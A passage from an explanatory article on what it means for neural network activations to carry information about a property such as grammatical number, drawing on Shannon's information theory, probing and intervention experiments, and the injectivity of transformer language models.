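# Whether neural network activations carry information or implement a code: operational definitions

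## Activations, probes and Shannon's measure of information

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. A language model, for instance, takes in text and produces a probability for every word that might come next. It computes thousands of intermediate numbers along the way, and interpretability research tries to explain how those numbers relate to the input and output. Its findings usually link a place inside the network with some property of the input, and researchers describe these links with a small set of verbs.

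Grammatical number, whether a subject is singular or plural, is a convenient property to follow, because English makes the verb depend on it ("the key is", "the keys are"). Papers on the subject contain sentences like these:

- Layer 12 carries information about number.
- The model encodes number.
- The model represents number.

They sound interchangeable, but different evidence would sink each of them.

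The claim that activations at layer 12 carry information about whether the subject is singular or plural would be false if the activations had the same distribution in both cases. Nobody could then use them to do better than guess, even with unlimited computing power. Whether the claim is true doesn't depend on what the model goes on to write.

"Encodes" is more ambiguous. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) give "here is a set of neurons encoding the number of the subject" as an example of a claim about implementation, but the wording doesn't specify whether anything later in the network responds to those neurons. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) describes a tradition of training a classifier to predict a property from a network's activations and treating high accuracy as a sign that the network encodes the property. In that sense, "encodes"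 adds little to "carries information". Lasri and colleagues use the word only for the part of the internal state that the model relies on to extract the property. There would be evidence against their version of the claim if the model's verbs were still as accurate after the singular-plural difference was removed from that part.

"Represents" has an even wider range of meanings. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, notes that machine-learning researchers often call any intermediate state of a network a representation, and in that sense no experiment could show that a network lacks one. Philosophers of cognitive science also require, among other things, that the state can misrepresent the input. For example, if a model writes "the keys to the cabinet is" because it has misrepresented the keys as singular, correcting its internal state should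 change the verb to "are". If many such corrections left the verb unchanged, that would count against the claim of misrepresentation.

The claims also come apart in practice. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, studied Pythia-70m, a small open language model, with sparse autoencoders: second networks that they trained to rewrite the model's internal numbers as sums of a few directions, or features, from a large learned dictionary. When they removed plural features from the words for plural subjects, the model produced singular verbs. But Pythia-70m also marks plural nouns with more features than have any effect on the verb when one alters them. The surplus features carry information about number, and as far as verb agreement goes the model does not seem to use them. (They may matter for something else, such as a later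 choice between "it" and "they".)

Disputes of this kind need operational definitions, which name the procedure for finding out whether a term applies. For example, mineralogists call one stone harder than another if it scratches the other. Harding similarly requires any account of representation in networks to make it possible, at least in principle, to test for a representation. An operational definition of "layer 12 carries information about number" would have to specify the network, the inputs, the procedure applied to the activations at layer 12, and what result would count as failure.

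### Cutting the network in two

In all the definitions, the researcher first chooses a layer of the network. The activation h(x) is the vector of numbers that the network computes at that layer for the input x. The upstream part of the network computes h(x) from x, and the downstream part computes the output from h(x). This division depends on the layer chosen, so a component downstream of one layer can be upstream of a later one.

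Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, process text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a separate vector for each token at each layer. Lasri and colleagues used BERT, an early transformer that fills in masked words. It has 12 layers, and each vector has 768 numbers. The downstream part receives the whole row of vectors, so a researcher who studies the vector at a single position sees only part of what crosses the cut.

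A researcher can do two basic things at the cut. The first is to read the activation with a probe, a classifier trained to predict a property from activations and then tested on activations not used in training. The simplest probe multiplies each of the 768 numbers by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a probability that the subject is plural. High accuracy shows that the property can be decoded from the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that low accuracy may mean either that the information is absent or that the probe is too weak to find it.

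The other is to intervene by changing an activation while the network runs and observing the effect on the output. Hao (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, located a small set of directions in BERT's activations that separate singular from plural, and flipped activations to the opposite side. BERT's verbs were 91% correct before the flip and up to 85% incorrect after it. A probe score could not have established this, because a probe doesn't change the network's behaviour. A null result is harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues warn that the network may still be using the information even if its behaviour doesn't change, because a second copy elsewhere may serve the same function.

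### Why the inputs come first

The information in an activation has a numerical value only once someone has fixed a probability distribution over inputs. With the usual settings, a trained network gives the same activation every time it processes the same sentence, so all the uncertainty comes from which sentence it is given. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) illustrates the point with a machine that computes the successive digits of π. The machine has an entropy of zero, since anyone who knows what it is doing can predict each digit. An engineer may still choose to ignore that knowledge and treat the same machine's digits as random, in which case each digit counts for about 3.3 bits.

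In interpretability, the distribution comes from the dataset or from whatever task the researcher has in mind. Lasri and colleagues state in a footnote that the distribution over sentences induces the distribution over a model's activations. A single activation therefore has no amount of information about grammatical number. Harding compares asking how much it has to asking for the mutual information between a property and a constant. Only the pattern of activations across many inputs can carry information, in the sense that the formulas below make exact.

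The choice of dataset can distort a measurement of how much information a unit carries. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) tests six language models on 1,200 prompts, 600 with singular subjects and 600 with plural ones, and pairs each subject with a distracting noun of the opposite number ("the keys to the cabinet"). This is a sensible way to test agreement, but a unit that responded only to the second noun would carry complete information about the subject's number on these prompts, because the two nouns always differ in number. In ordinary prose, where the two nouns often agree, the same unit would carry much less.

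### Entropy and mutual information

Let Z be the property, here plural or singular, and let p(z) be the probability of each value. Entropy is the average uncertainty about Z:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

With base-2 logarithms, entropy is measured in bits. A variable with two equally likely values has 1 bit of entropy, the maximum for two values. If every sentence in the dataset had a plural subject, H(Z) would be zero, and no activation could carry information about grammatical number.

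Conditional entropy is the average uncertainty about Z that remains once one knows the activation:

H(Z | h) = −Σ p(h) Σ p(z | h) log₂ p(z | h)

The outer sum runs over the activations that occur, the inner one over the values of Z. (For a continuous range of activations an integral replaces the outer sum.) Mutual information is the difference between the two, the average reduction in uncertainty about Z from learning h:

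I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Mutual information is never negative, and it is symmetric, so h carries as much information about Z as Z does about h. It also puts no limit on how the information is extracted, which is its main weakness as a definition.

For example, suppose half of 1,000 sentences have plural subjects and half have singular ones. A single unit (one of the numbers in the activation) is either on or off for each sentence, and its state correctly indicates whether the subject is singular or plural 90% of the time.

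| | Plural subject | Singular subject |
|---|---|---|
| Unit on | 450 | 50 |
| Unit off | 50 | 450 |

Before looking at the unit, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If the unit is on, the subject is plural with probability 450/500, or 0.9. If it is off, the subject is singular with probability 0.9. Either way what remains is the entropy of a 90–10 split, which one can write as H(0.1):

H(0.1) = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.332 + 0.137 = 0.469 bits

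I(Z; h) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits

So a unit that is right nine times out of ten carries only a little more than half of the available information, not the nine-tenths that most people expect. Shannon anticipated this mistake with the example of a telegraph line that transmits 1,000 binary digits a second and gets 1 in 100 wrong. The line conveys 919 bits of information a second, rather than 990, because the receiver does not know which digits are wrong. At an error rate of one half, the line conveys no information, even though half the received digits are still right, because flipping a coin would do equally well.

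Shannon also gave the missing part a concrete meaning. In his setup, an observer sees both the true message and the received one, and sends corrections over a side line. The conditional entropy is the smallest capacity this line needs. For the unit above, over a long run of sentences, it is about 469 binary digits per 1,000 sentences, the number needed to identify where the 100 errors are.

A unit that was wrong 90% of the time would also carry 0.531 bits, since anyone who knew this could reverse its signal. Mutual information does not depend on which state goes with which value, but it depends heavily on the mix of sentences. If the unit is exactly as reliable as before but only 10% of subjects are plural, the starting uncertainty is 0.469 bits and the unit removes only 0.211 bits of it. When the unit is on, the subject is as likely to be singular as plural, because false alarms from the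 many singular sentences are as common as true signals from the few plural ones. Always answering "singular" without looking at the unit would also be right 90% of the time. A report that a unit is "90% accurate on number" is therefore nearly meaningless without the proportions in the dataset.

### Processing cannot add information

One theorem about mutual information does a great deal of work in this field. Suppose the network computes h from x, and some further procedure g computes a result from h and looks at nothing else that depends on x. The data processing inequality then states:

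I(Z; g(h)) ≤ I(Z; h) ≤ I(Z; x)

An activation cannot contain more information about number than the sentence does, and no computation on the activation can increase that information.

This gives a necessary condition for the downstream part. If BERT's choice between "is" and "are" varies with the subject's grammatical number, information about that number must have passed through every cut between the input and the choice. Lasri and colleagues use this step to argue that a property must be extractable for the model to use it, but they add that extractability is not sufficient. Their probes removed nearly all the uncertainty about the grammatical number of nouns and verbs at every layer of BERT, yet they still had to intervene to find out which of that information the model used.

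In a transformer, the data processing inequality holds for the whole row of activations at a layer, and applying it to a single token position will give wrong answers. Information about the subject can increase at one position from one layer to the next, because the network copies it in from other positions. Lasri and colleagues found that information about grammatical number passes from the noun to its verb between layers 3 and 8, mostly through other words in the sentence.

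The inequality also covers probes, since a probe's guess is computed from h. A probe that does better than chance on fresh examples is evidence that h contains the information. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) treats probing as an upper bound on the information a model could use. That is true of an ideal decoder, which makes the best possible guess whatever computation this takes, but it is not a safe assumption for an actual probe. As Harding explains, a probe's average cross-entropy loss can only overstate the remaining uncertainty, so a probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the downstream part of the model may extract something the probe missed.

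### Shannon's communication scheme

Shannon devised these quantities for a particular arrangement, and the vocabulary of encoding and decoding comes along with it. In outline:

source → encoder → channel → decoder → destination

In Shannon's account, the source selects a message. The engineer has to treat it as "one selected from a set of possible messages", since the system must work for all of them. The encoder, which Shannon called the transmitter, turns the message into a signal, as a telegraph operator turns letters into dots and dashes. The channel, such as a wire or a radio band, carries the signal, and noise may alter it there. The decoder, which he called the receiver, ordinarily inverts the encoder's operation and passes the recovered message to the destination, the person or thing it was meant for. Weaver (1949), who explained the theory to a general audience, called the receiver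 "a sort of inverse transmitter" and used the example of conversation, in which the speaker's brain is the source, the voice is the transmitter and the listener's ear is the receiver.

A neural network can be mapped onto this diagram, with the upstream part as encoder, the activation as signal and the downstream part as decoder. Harding uses the labels encoder and decoder for these two parts. The formulas transfer because they need only two variables and a joint distribution, but the roles transfer less well. A telegraph engineer builds both ends of the line and gives both operators the same code table, whereas training fits the two parts of a network to each other without anyone writing such a table. The downstream part also doesn't usually restore the message. BERT, for example, outputs probabilities for words, not a reconstruction of the subject's grammatical number. The probe does try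 to recover number from the signal, but it is a second receiver added by the researcher.

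## What Shannon warned against

Researchers in other fields were already borrowing Shannon's vocabulary in the early 1950s. In *The Bandwagon*, a one-page editorial for information theorists, Shannon (1956) listed biology, psychology, linguistics, physics, economics and the theory of organization among these fields, and wrote that information theory had "perhaps been ballooned to an importance beyond its actual accomplishments". John Pierce, a friend and colleague of Shannon's at Bell Labs, judged in *The Early Days of Information Theory* (1973) that most of the papers published on the subject through 1950 were irrelevant to Shannon's work.

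The editorial contains several separate claims. Each of them applies to a different mistake that one can make about activations.

### A specific direction and a deductive core

Shannon's first point was that the basic results of information theory are aimed in a very specific direction, which is not necessarily relevant to psychology or the social sciences. In 1948 he had described the problem as reproducing at one point a message selected at another. BERT's downstream part chooses a word instead of reproducing a message. Results about reproducing messages may still help explain how it does that, but someone has to show that the two problems are alike in the relevant ways.

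Shannon also called the hard core of the theory a branch of mathematics, "a strictly deductive system". Its results therefore depend on its premises, some of which are easy to overlook. Unless otherwise stated, the 1948 paper assumes an ergodic source, meaning roughly that every long stretch of its output has the same statistics. Shannon's example of a non-ergodic source picks one process with probability 0.2 or another with probability 0.8, then keeps to that choice forever. Anyone who recorded a single sequence, however long, would measure only one process and mistake it for the mixture. A researcher who makes a claim about English in general using activations from one very long legal contract runs the same risk.

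The assumption that samples are independent can also fail. In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby applied the information bottleneck theory to deep networks, which prompted a series of attempts to measure mutual information inside layers. According to *A Probabilistic Representation of Deep Learning for Improving The Information Theoretic Interpretability* (2020), the usual estimation methods require a layer's activations to be independent samples from one distribution, and researchers who start from different probabilistic models reach conflicting explanations of the same networks. In a language model, activations at neighbouring tokens of a sentence are not independent, so a thousand activations from twenty sentences are much weaker evidence than a thousand from a thousand sentences.

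### Hypothesis and experiment

Shannon wanted researchers who borrowed information theory to understand its mathematics and its use in communication before applying it elsewhere. Even then, he wrote, an application takes a slow process of hypothesis and experiment, not just "translating words to a new domain".

Calling the upstream part of a network an encoder and the downstream part a decoder is a harmless translation of words that predicts nothing. Hao's claim that BERT uses a few directions in its activations to pick its verbs is a hypothesis, because flipping the activations along those directions might have left the verbs unchanged.

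Shannon wrote that if people sometimes behave like an ideal decoder, this is an experimental fact, not a mathematical one, and needs testing in a wide variety of situations. The variety matters because the best guess depends on the distribution of inputs. Take the unit from the previous section that is right about number 90% of the time, and suppose a network has learned on balanced text to answer "plural" when the unit is on and "singular" when it is off. An ideal decoder using only this unit would give the same answers on balanced text, so a test there couldn't distinguish the two. But if only 50 subjects in 1,000 are plural, the unit is on for 45 plural subjects and 95 singular ones. The ideal decoder would then always answer "singular" and make 50 mistakes, while the network would make 100.

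Despite the warning in his editorial, Shannon believed that many of information theory's concepts would prove useful in other fields, and he found some of the results already promising. He also criticized his own field, urging it to publish fewer and better papers. In *Claude E. Shannon*, Noll pairs the warning with Pierce's remark that information theory "is not nonsense just because much nonsense has been written about it".

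### Meaning, and Weaver's wider reading

"Information" is the word most likely to mislead. In 1948 Shannon granted that messages often have meaning, in that they refer to things in the world. He considered this irrelevant to the engineering problem, where only the selection of one message from a set matters.

Ralph Hartley, an earlier Bell Labs engineer, had taken the same step in 1928. Nautilus' *How Information Got Re-Invented* (2017) recounts that Hartley imagined a telegraph whose key is controlled by a ball rolling into one of three pockets. The line transmits the resulting gibberish just as well as a sensible telegram. Hartley concluded that an estimate of the line's capacity should ignore interpretation and depend only on whether the receiver can distinguish one selection from another.

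Mutual information also does not depend on meaning. If a unit carries 0.531 bits about whether a subject is singular or plural, that figure measures how well the unit's state separates sentences with singular subjects from sentences with plural ones. The figure would be the same if nothing in the network ever used that state as a sign of number.

Weaver (1949), in *Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, wanted more from the theory. He divided communication into three levels:

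- Level A, the technical problem: how accurately can one transmit the symbols?
- Level B, the semantic problem: how precisely do the symbols convey the intended meaning?
- Level C, the effectiveness problem: how well does the received meaning affect conduct in the desired way?

Weaver agreed that we must not confuse information with meaning. A choice between the whole King James Bible and the word "Yes" carries only one bit if both messages are equally likely. But he also held that the theory of level A is, to a significant degree, a theory of levels B and C.

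One of his arguments for this is sound. Levels B and C can use only as much accuracy as level A makes available, so any limit on the signal also limits what it can mean or do. But the converse doesn't hold, as the surplus plural features in Pythia-70m show.

The rest is mostly analogy. Weaver suggested adding a "semantic receiver" to Shannon's diagram, which would decode the message a second time to suit its audience, and a source of "semantic noise". He gave no way to measure either. He also thought a general theory would need to consider the audience's capacity as well as the channel's, and remarked in passing that "even the words are right!" Shannon thought such a coincidence of words insufficient, though he named nobody when he said so in 1956. Weaver himself claimed only that the subject was now ready for "a real theory of meaning".

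### How coding theorems give bits a practical meaning

Shannon measured uncertainty with entropy, which he defined using logarithms of probabilities. He proved that entropy is the only measure, apart from the choice of unit, that meets three reasonable requirements. It changes smoothly with the probabilities, grows with the number of equally likely options, and gives a consistent total when one splits a choice into two stages. He wrote that this theorem was not necessary to the theory and that the real justification of his definitions would lie in their implications.

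The implications are theorems about codes. One of Shannon's examples is a source that produces four letters, independently of each other, with unequal probabilities:

| Letter | Probability | Code |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0 |
| B | 1/4 | 10 |
| C | 1/8 | 110 |
| D | 1/8 | 111 |

The entropy is 1.75 bits per letter. This code uses an average of 1.75 binary digits per letter, and no code that lets the receiver recover the letters uses fewer. An engineer can therefore use the entropy to determine how many digits per letter the line has to carry.

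For a noisy line the corresponding quantity is capacity, the largest mutual information between what goes in and what comes out, over all possible sources. *Finite Blocklength Analysis of Multiple Access Channels with/without Cooperation* (2018) gives its operational definition: the highest rate at which some pair of encoder and decoder can make the probability of error as small as one likes. If the line flips each digit with probability 0.1, the capacity is

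C = 1 − H(0.1) ≈ 0.531 bits per use

This is the same number as for the unit that is right 90% of the time, because the line and the unit have the same table of probabilities. For the line, however, the number comes with a guarantee that holds only under certain conditions.

The obvious way to reduce errors on a noisy line is to repeat each digit. If the sender transmits every digit three times and the receiver takes a majority vote, the error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%. Five repetitions reduce it to about 0.9%, but the sender must then transmit five digits for each digit of the message. Shannon proved that other codes can make the error rate as small as desired without the message rate shrinking to zero.

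In outline, Shannon's proof uses long blocks of digits. In a block of 1,000 digits, the noise flips about 100, and any received block could plausibly have come from about 2⁴⁶⁹ different sent blocks. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible blocks, so there is room for roughly 2¹⁰⁰⁰ / 2⁴⁶⁹ = 2⁵³¹ messages whose noisy versions seldom overlap. Shannon showed that if one assigns messages to blocks at random, at any rate below capacity, the chance of confusing two messages approaches zero as the blocks get longer. No code can achieve this at rates above capacity.

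Short blocks fall well short of the limit. Polyanskiy, Poor and Verdú (2010), in *Channel Coding Rate in the Finite Blocklength Regime*, showed that the best rate for blocks of length n and error probability ε is close to

C − √(V/n) · Q⁻¹(ε)

V measures how much the noise varies from block to block, and Q⁻¹(ε) is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed variable exceeds with probability ε. For the line that flips 10% of digits, V is about 0.90. At a failure rate of one block in 1,000, the formula gives roughly a quarter of a bit per use for blocks of 100 digits, 0.44 for blocks of 1,000 and 0.50 for blocks of 10,000.

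The receiver also needs a decoder built for the code. Shannon illustrated this with a code by Richard Hamming and an artificially well-behaved kind of noise, which flips either one digit in a block of seven or none, all eight cases being equally likely. Four of the digits, at positions 3, 5, 6 and 7, carry the message. The sender sets the other three so that these sums are even:

- α = X₄ + X₅ + X₆ + X₇
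- β = X₂ + X₃ + X₆ + X₇
- γ = X₁ + X₃ + X₅ + X₇

The message 1011 becomes 0110011. If noise flips the sixth digit, 0110001 arrives. The receiver finds α odd, β odd and γ even, writes 1 for odd and 0 for even, and gets 110, which is binary for 6, the position of the error. With these checks the receiver recovers every message. A receiver that got the same signal and knew where the four message digits were, but didn't know the checks, would get all four right only half the time.

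### One forward pass and a fixed reader

A language model produces its next word in a single forward pass, one run of the computation from input to output. Running the same sentence again gives the same activation, so repetition doesn't average out mistakes. The upstream part also doesn't encode the grammatical number of 1,000 sentences together before the downstream part produces the first verb. The reader, the component that responds to the activation, is whatever training produced.

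This affects how useful 0.531 bits are. Two units can each carry that much information about the subject's number on a balanced set of sentences. The first is wrong 10% of the time. The second has three states: singular, plural and blank. It is blank for 46.9% of the sentences, whatever the subject's number, and correct for the rest. For an engineer who can use long blocks, lines with these two kinds of noise are equally good. But a network that must choose one verb now, using only the unit, will get at least 10% of verbs wrong with the first unit and about 23% with the second, because it has to guess whenever the second is blank.

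The analogy with coding may still hold in places. BERT's activations have plenty of room for redundant copies of a single property, and later layers could in principle compare the copies as Hamming's receiver compares digits. But that would have to be discovered by studying BERT, since it doesn't follow from the formula for mutual information.

### Guarantees that need no channel

Not all results in information theory depend on long blocks or matched decoders. The data processing inequality needs only a joint distribution and a chain of computations. In *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, Scarlett and Cevher (2019) survey impossibility results in statistics and machine learning that hold for any algorithm. Fano's inequality, which Robert Fano proved in the early 1950s, is the oldest tool for deriving these results and, in their view, arguably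 still the most versatile.

Let Z be a property with k possible values, let a decoder guess Z from the activation h, and let Pₑ be the probability that the guess is wrong. Fano's inequality states:

H(Pₑ) + Pₑ log₂(k − 1) ≥ H(Z | h)

When Z has two values, the second term is zero and the proof is short. Suppose someone who knows h, and therefore the decoder's guess, is told whether the guess is right. They then know Z. So their uncertainty about Z given h alone can't have exceeded their uncertainty about whether the guess was right, which is at most H(Pₑ).

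For an activation that carries 0.531 bits about number on a balanced set of sentences, this gives

H(Pₑ) ≥ 1 − 0.531 = 0.469 = H(0.1)

H(Pₑ) rises from 0 to 1 as the error rate rises from 0 to one half, and is 0.469 at an error rate of 10%. No decoder that uses only this activation can be wrong less than 10% of the time. This limit applies to any probe and to the rest of the network, for a single forward pass.

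Fano's inequality rules out error rates below 10% here, but it doesn't guarantee that any decoder reaches 10%, as the unit with the blank state shows. It also requires the true mutual information or an upper bound on it. A probe supplies only a lower bound, so putting a probe's score into the inequality doesn't show that the network cannot do better.

### Four questions for a claim about activations

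Shannon's cautions translate into four questions that one can put to any sentence of the form "this layer encodes number":

1. Which variables, and under which distribution? The answer names the property, the exact activations (one unit, one token position or a whole row) and the set of inputs.
2. Which premises does the conclusion need? Fano's inequality needs a joint distribution and a ceiling on the information. Capacity needs long blocks and a matched code as well, and an estimate from samples may need the samples to be independent.
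3. Which decoder? It could be an ideal one, a probe of a stated kind, or the downstream part of the network itself. A result about one of these says little about the others until someone has compared them.
4. Which experiment could show the claim to be false? Decoding on fresh examples may be enough for a claim that an activation carries information, but a claim about how the network reads it needs an intervention, on more than one kind of input.

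## Mutual information as a definition of carrying information

The simplest way to make "carries information about" exact is to equate it with positive mutual information. An activation h then carries information about a property Z, for a given distribution of inputs, if and only if

I(Z; h) > 0

A stricter version requires a minimum amount of information, such as half a bit. Neither version depends on a choice of probe, and both give sensible results in some cases. For example, GPT-style language models process text from left to right, so the activation at the first word cannot depend on later words. If every sentence in the dataset begins with "the", the activation at that position never varies, and it carries 0 bits about whether the next word is "key" or "keys".

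The trouble begins at positions after the noun, where the activation depends on everything the model has read so far.

### Every layer carries everything

Take 1,024 equally likely prompts, half of them with plural subjects. The entropy of the prompt, H(X), is log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. Now suppose that the map from prompts to activations is injective, which means that no two prompts share an activation. Anyone who knew the activation could in principle look up the prompt, so no uncertainty about it would remain:

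I(X; h) = H(X) − H(X | h) = 10 − 0 = 10 bits

For guessing any property Z, knowing h would also be as good as knowing the prompt:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h) = H(Z) − H(Z | X) = I(Z; X)

For grammatical number, the mutual information is 1 bit at layer 1 and at layer 12, whether the network is trained or has random weights. If half the prompts contain an odd number of letters, every layer also carries 1 bit about whether the number of letters is odd. A higher threshold doesn't help, because I(Z; X) depends only on the dataset, so a property that passes a threshold of half a bit at one layer passes it at every layer.

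Therefore, as long as the map is injective, no experiment on the network can refute a claim made under this definition. The mutual information is zero only for properties about which the prompts themselves contain no information, such as the result of a later coin toss.

A few exceptions to injectivity reduce the mutual information only slightly. If two of the 1,024 prompts shared an activation, 1 bit of uncertainty would remain for those two, and I(X; h) would fall from 10 bits to 9.998. A hundred such pairs would lower it to about 9.8 bits.

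The same problem affects single units. The unit in the earlier example, which indicated number correctly 90% of the time, carried 0.531 bits because the table recorded only whether it was on or off. In a real network, the unit has a value such as 0.7312. If each of the 1,000 sentences produces a different value, that one unit carries the full bit.

With continuous inputs, such as images whose pixels can take any value in a range, I(X; h) is typically infinite. Knowing a number between 0 and 1 to ten binary places gives 10 bits, and an exact copy of it gives more bits than any finite figure. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, set out both cases for deterministic networks whose units use a strictly increasing function such as tanh: I(X; h) is infinite for continuous inputs and equal to H(X) for discrete ones. (I(Z; h) stays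 finite when Z has finitely many values, since it cannot exceed H(Z).)

### The argument against probing for information

Pimentel and colleagues (2020) applied this reasoning to linguistics in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They considered representations, such as BERT's, that a model computes from a whole sentence. By the data processing inequality, such a representation contains at most as much information about syntax as the sentence does, and exactly as much if the map from sentences to representations is injective. In that case, we can tell without training a probe whether BERT's representations contain information about syntax, and the answer is the same for every injective model.

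Pimentel and colleagues argued that a researcher who wants to estimate mutual information should use the most accurate probe available, because it gives the tightest bound. Many researchers had preferred simple probes because they worried that a powerful one might learn the task by itself instead of finding structure in the representation. Representations can differ in how easy the information is to extract, but mutual information does not measure that.

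The argument is valid, but in 2020 injectivity was an assumption, and a doubtful one, because several parts of a transformer discard information when taken separately. Layer normalization, for example, rescales vectors, so a vector and its double produce almost the same output.

### The injectivity theorem

In October 2025 a proof appeared for a large class of language models. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, considered decoder-only transformers, the left-to-right type. They made these assumptions:

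- The vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite.
- Every component is real-analytic, which means that near each point a convergent power series describes it. The activation functions tanh and GELU qualify, but ReLU, which has a kink at zero, does not.
- The initial parameters come from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

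Under these assumptions, with probability one, any two different prompts produce different activations at the last token of the final layer. The theorem does not cover BERT, which reads in both directions.

The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' activations as a function of the model's parameters. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, like a curve on a sheet of paper. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing one setting of the parameters that separates the two prompts, for instance by making an attention head attend almost entirely to the first token where they differ. Random initialization therefore has zero probability of giving the two prompts the same activations. Nikolaou and colleagues also show that training keeps this probability at zero, because no gradient descent step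 maps a region of positive volume onto a set of measure zero. Since the number of prompts is finite, the result holds for all pairs at once.

Nothing in this proof depends on what the model has learned. Training comes in only as something that might have spoiled injectivity. (Sutter and colleagues had proved a version for untrained transformers earlier in 2025, in work on a parallel problem with causal abstraction.)

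The result extends to earlier layers. The model computes its final activation from the whole row of activations at any earlier layer, so that row must also differ between any two prompts. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (Von Strauss, 2025) considers the last token's activation alone and shows that, at each layer, either some pair of prompts produces the same activation whatever the parameters are, or almost all parameter settings give every prompt a different activation. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches a proof that the model's next-token probabilities also differ between any two prompts. If that is right, even a detail with no noticeable effect on what the model writes changes those probabilities slightly.

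### Collision tests and SIPIT

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in six trained language models. They took 100,000 prompts from four collections of web text, encyclopaedia articles and code, and compared the last-token activations of all pairs, about 5 billion in total. They counted a distance below 10⁻⁶ as a collision and found none. The smallest distance in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 after the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 at the end. Much of this growth probably occurs because the activation vectors get longer. In similar models, von Strauss found that the smallest distances stay roughly stable across layers when divided by the average length of the activations.

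In a harder test, they chose the ten prompts with the closest activations and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. For Gemma3-1B, this gave more than 343 billion pairs, and again none collided.

Their algorithm SIPIT goes further and recovers the prompt. It takes the activations at every position of one layer and works from left to right:

1. The first activation depends only on the first token. SIPIT runs the model on candidate tokens until one of them reproduces the observed activation.
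2. It keeps that token, appends candidates for the second position, and again looks for a match.
3. It repeats this until it reaches the end of the prompt.

SIPIT needs at most T × |V| trials to recover a prompt of T tokens, where |V| is the size of the vocabulary, and it uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, a tenth of them random strings of tokens, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's activations. It took 28 seconds per prompt on average, compared with about 65 minutes when it tried the candidates in random order.

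SIPIT needs the activations at every token position. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, describes it as working from the last token's activation, but Nikolaou and colleagues claim only that this activation determines the prompt in principle. They leave an efficient way of recovering the prompt from it to future work.

SIPIT shows how much a decoder may do under the mutual information definition. To find out from an untrained model's activations whether the subject of a sentence is plural, one could use SIPIT to recover the sentence, then read it and look at the noun. SIPIT recovers the sentence by repeatedly running the upstream part of the model on candidates and looking for matches with the activations. The knowledge of grammar comes entirely from the person reading the sentence, yet by this definition the untrained model's activations carry the full bit about number.

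Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that missing information is not the reason a probe fails. This is right for any property one can determine from the prompt. But by the same reasoning, a successful probe doesn't show that the information is there, since it would be there even if the probe had failed.

### Finite precision and near-collisions

The theorem is about real numbers, but computers store each number with finitely many bits, so its premises don't strictly hold for any model run on a computer. Von Strauss points out that an actual model's parameters lie on a finite grid, so the argument about gradient descent no longer strictly applies.

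With limited precision, collisions can even become unavoidable. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, start from a transformer that cannot tell apart inputs closer than some distance ε. If each input vector has d numbers and a length of at most r, the transformer can distinguish at most

(1 + 2r/ε)^(dm)

inputs consisting of m vectors. They use this to limit the number of different texts that a model can produce.

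A similar count works for a single activation. In Llama-3.1-8B the last token's activation has 4,096 numbers, which at 16 bits each makes 65,536 bits. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so specifying one token takes about 17 bits. Beyond roughly 3,900 tokens there are more possible prompts than possible activations, so some prompts must produce the same activation. The model accepts prompts more than thirty times as long. But nearly all of these possible prompts are gibberish, and ordinary text needs far fewer bits per token, so the count does not show that two prompts a person would write ever produce the same activation.

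The tests suggest that such collisions are at least rare. Von Strauss collected 100,000 texts and ran Llama-3 and Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters at 16-bit precision. No two prompts gave identical activations. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a noticeable share of activation pairs came within 0.01 of each other, but only in the earliest layers. The activations of longer prompts also tended to be closer together per differing token. Near-collisions do not affect mutual information, which assumes an ideal decoder that can distinguish any two activations that are not identical, but they might make prompts much harder for a probe or a later layer to tell apart.

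### The information bottleneck dispute

A few years earlier, the same property of mutual information had already misled researchers who were trying to explain why deep learning works. Their starting point was the information bottleneck, a principle from 1999 for summarizing data. One looks for a summary h of the input X that keeps at least α bits about a target Z and otherwise as little as possible:

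minimize I(X; h) subject to I(Z; h) ≥ α

*The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020) reviews the work that followed. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) argued that ordinary training solves this problem on its own. In their measurements, a network first had a short fitting phase, in which I(Z; h) rose, and then a long compression phase, in which I(X; h) fell. They interpreted compression as the network discarding irrelevant detail, and argued that this was why it did well on new examples.

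Saxe and colleagues (2018) repeated the measurements under other conditions and found compression only when the units used an activation function that flattens out at both ends, as tanh does at −1 and 1. The same network with ReLU units classified about as well but showed no compression.

Both groups were plotting a quantity that could not have changed. The network of Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had 4,096 equally likely inputs and tanh units, so the true I(X; h) was 12 bits at every layer throughout training. What moved was an estimate. To make the calculation feasible, both groups had divided the range of each unit into bins and recorded only the bin into which its value fell. As Goldfeld and colleagues explain, in a deterministic network this gives

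I(X; Bin(h)) = H(Bin(h))

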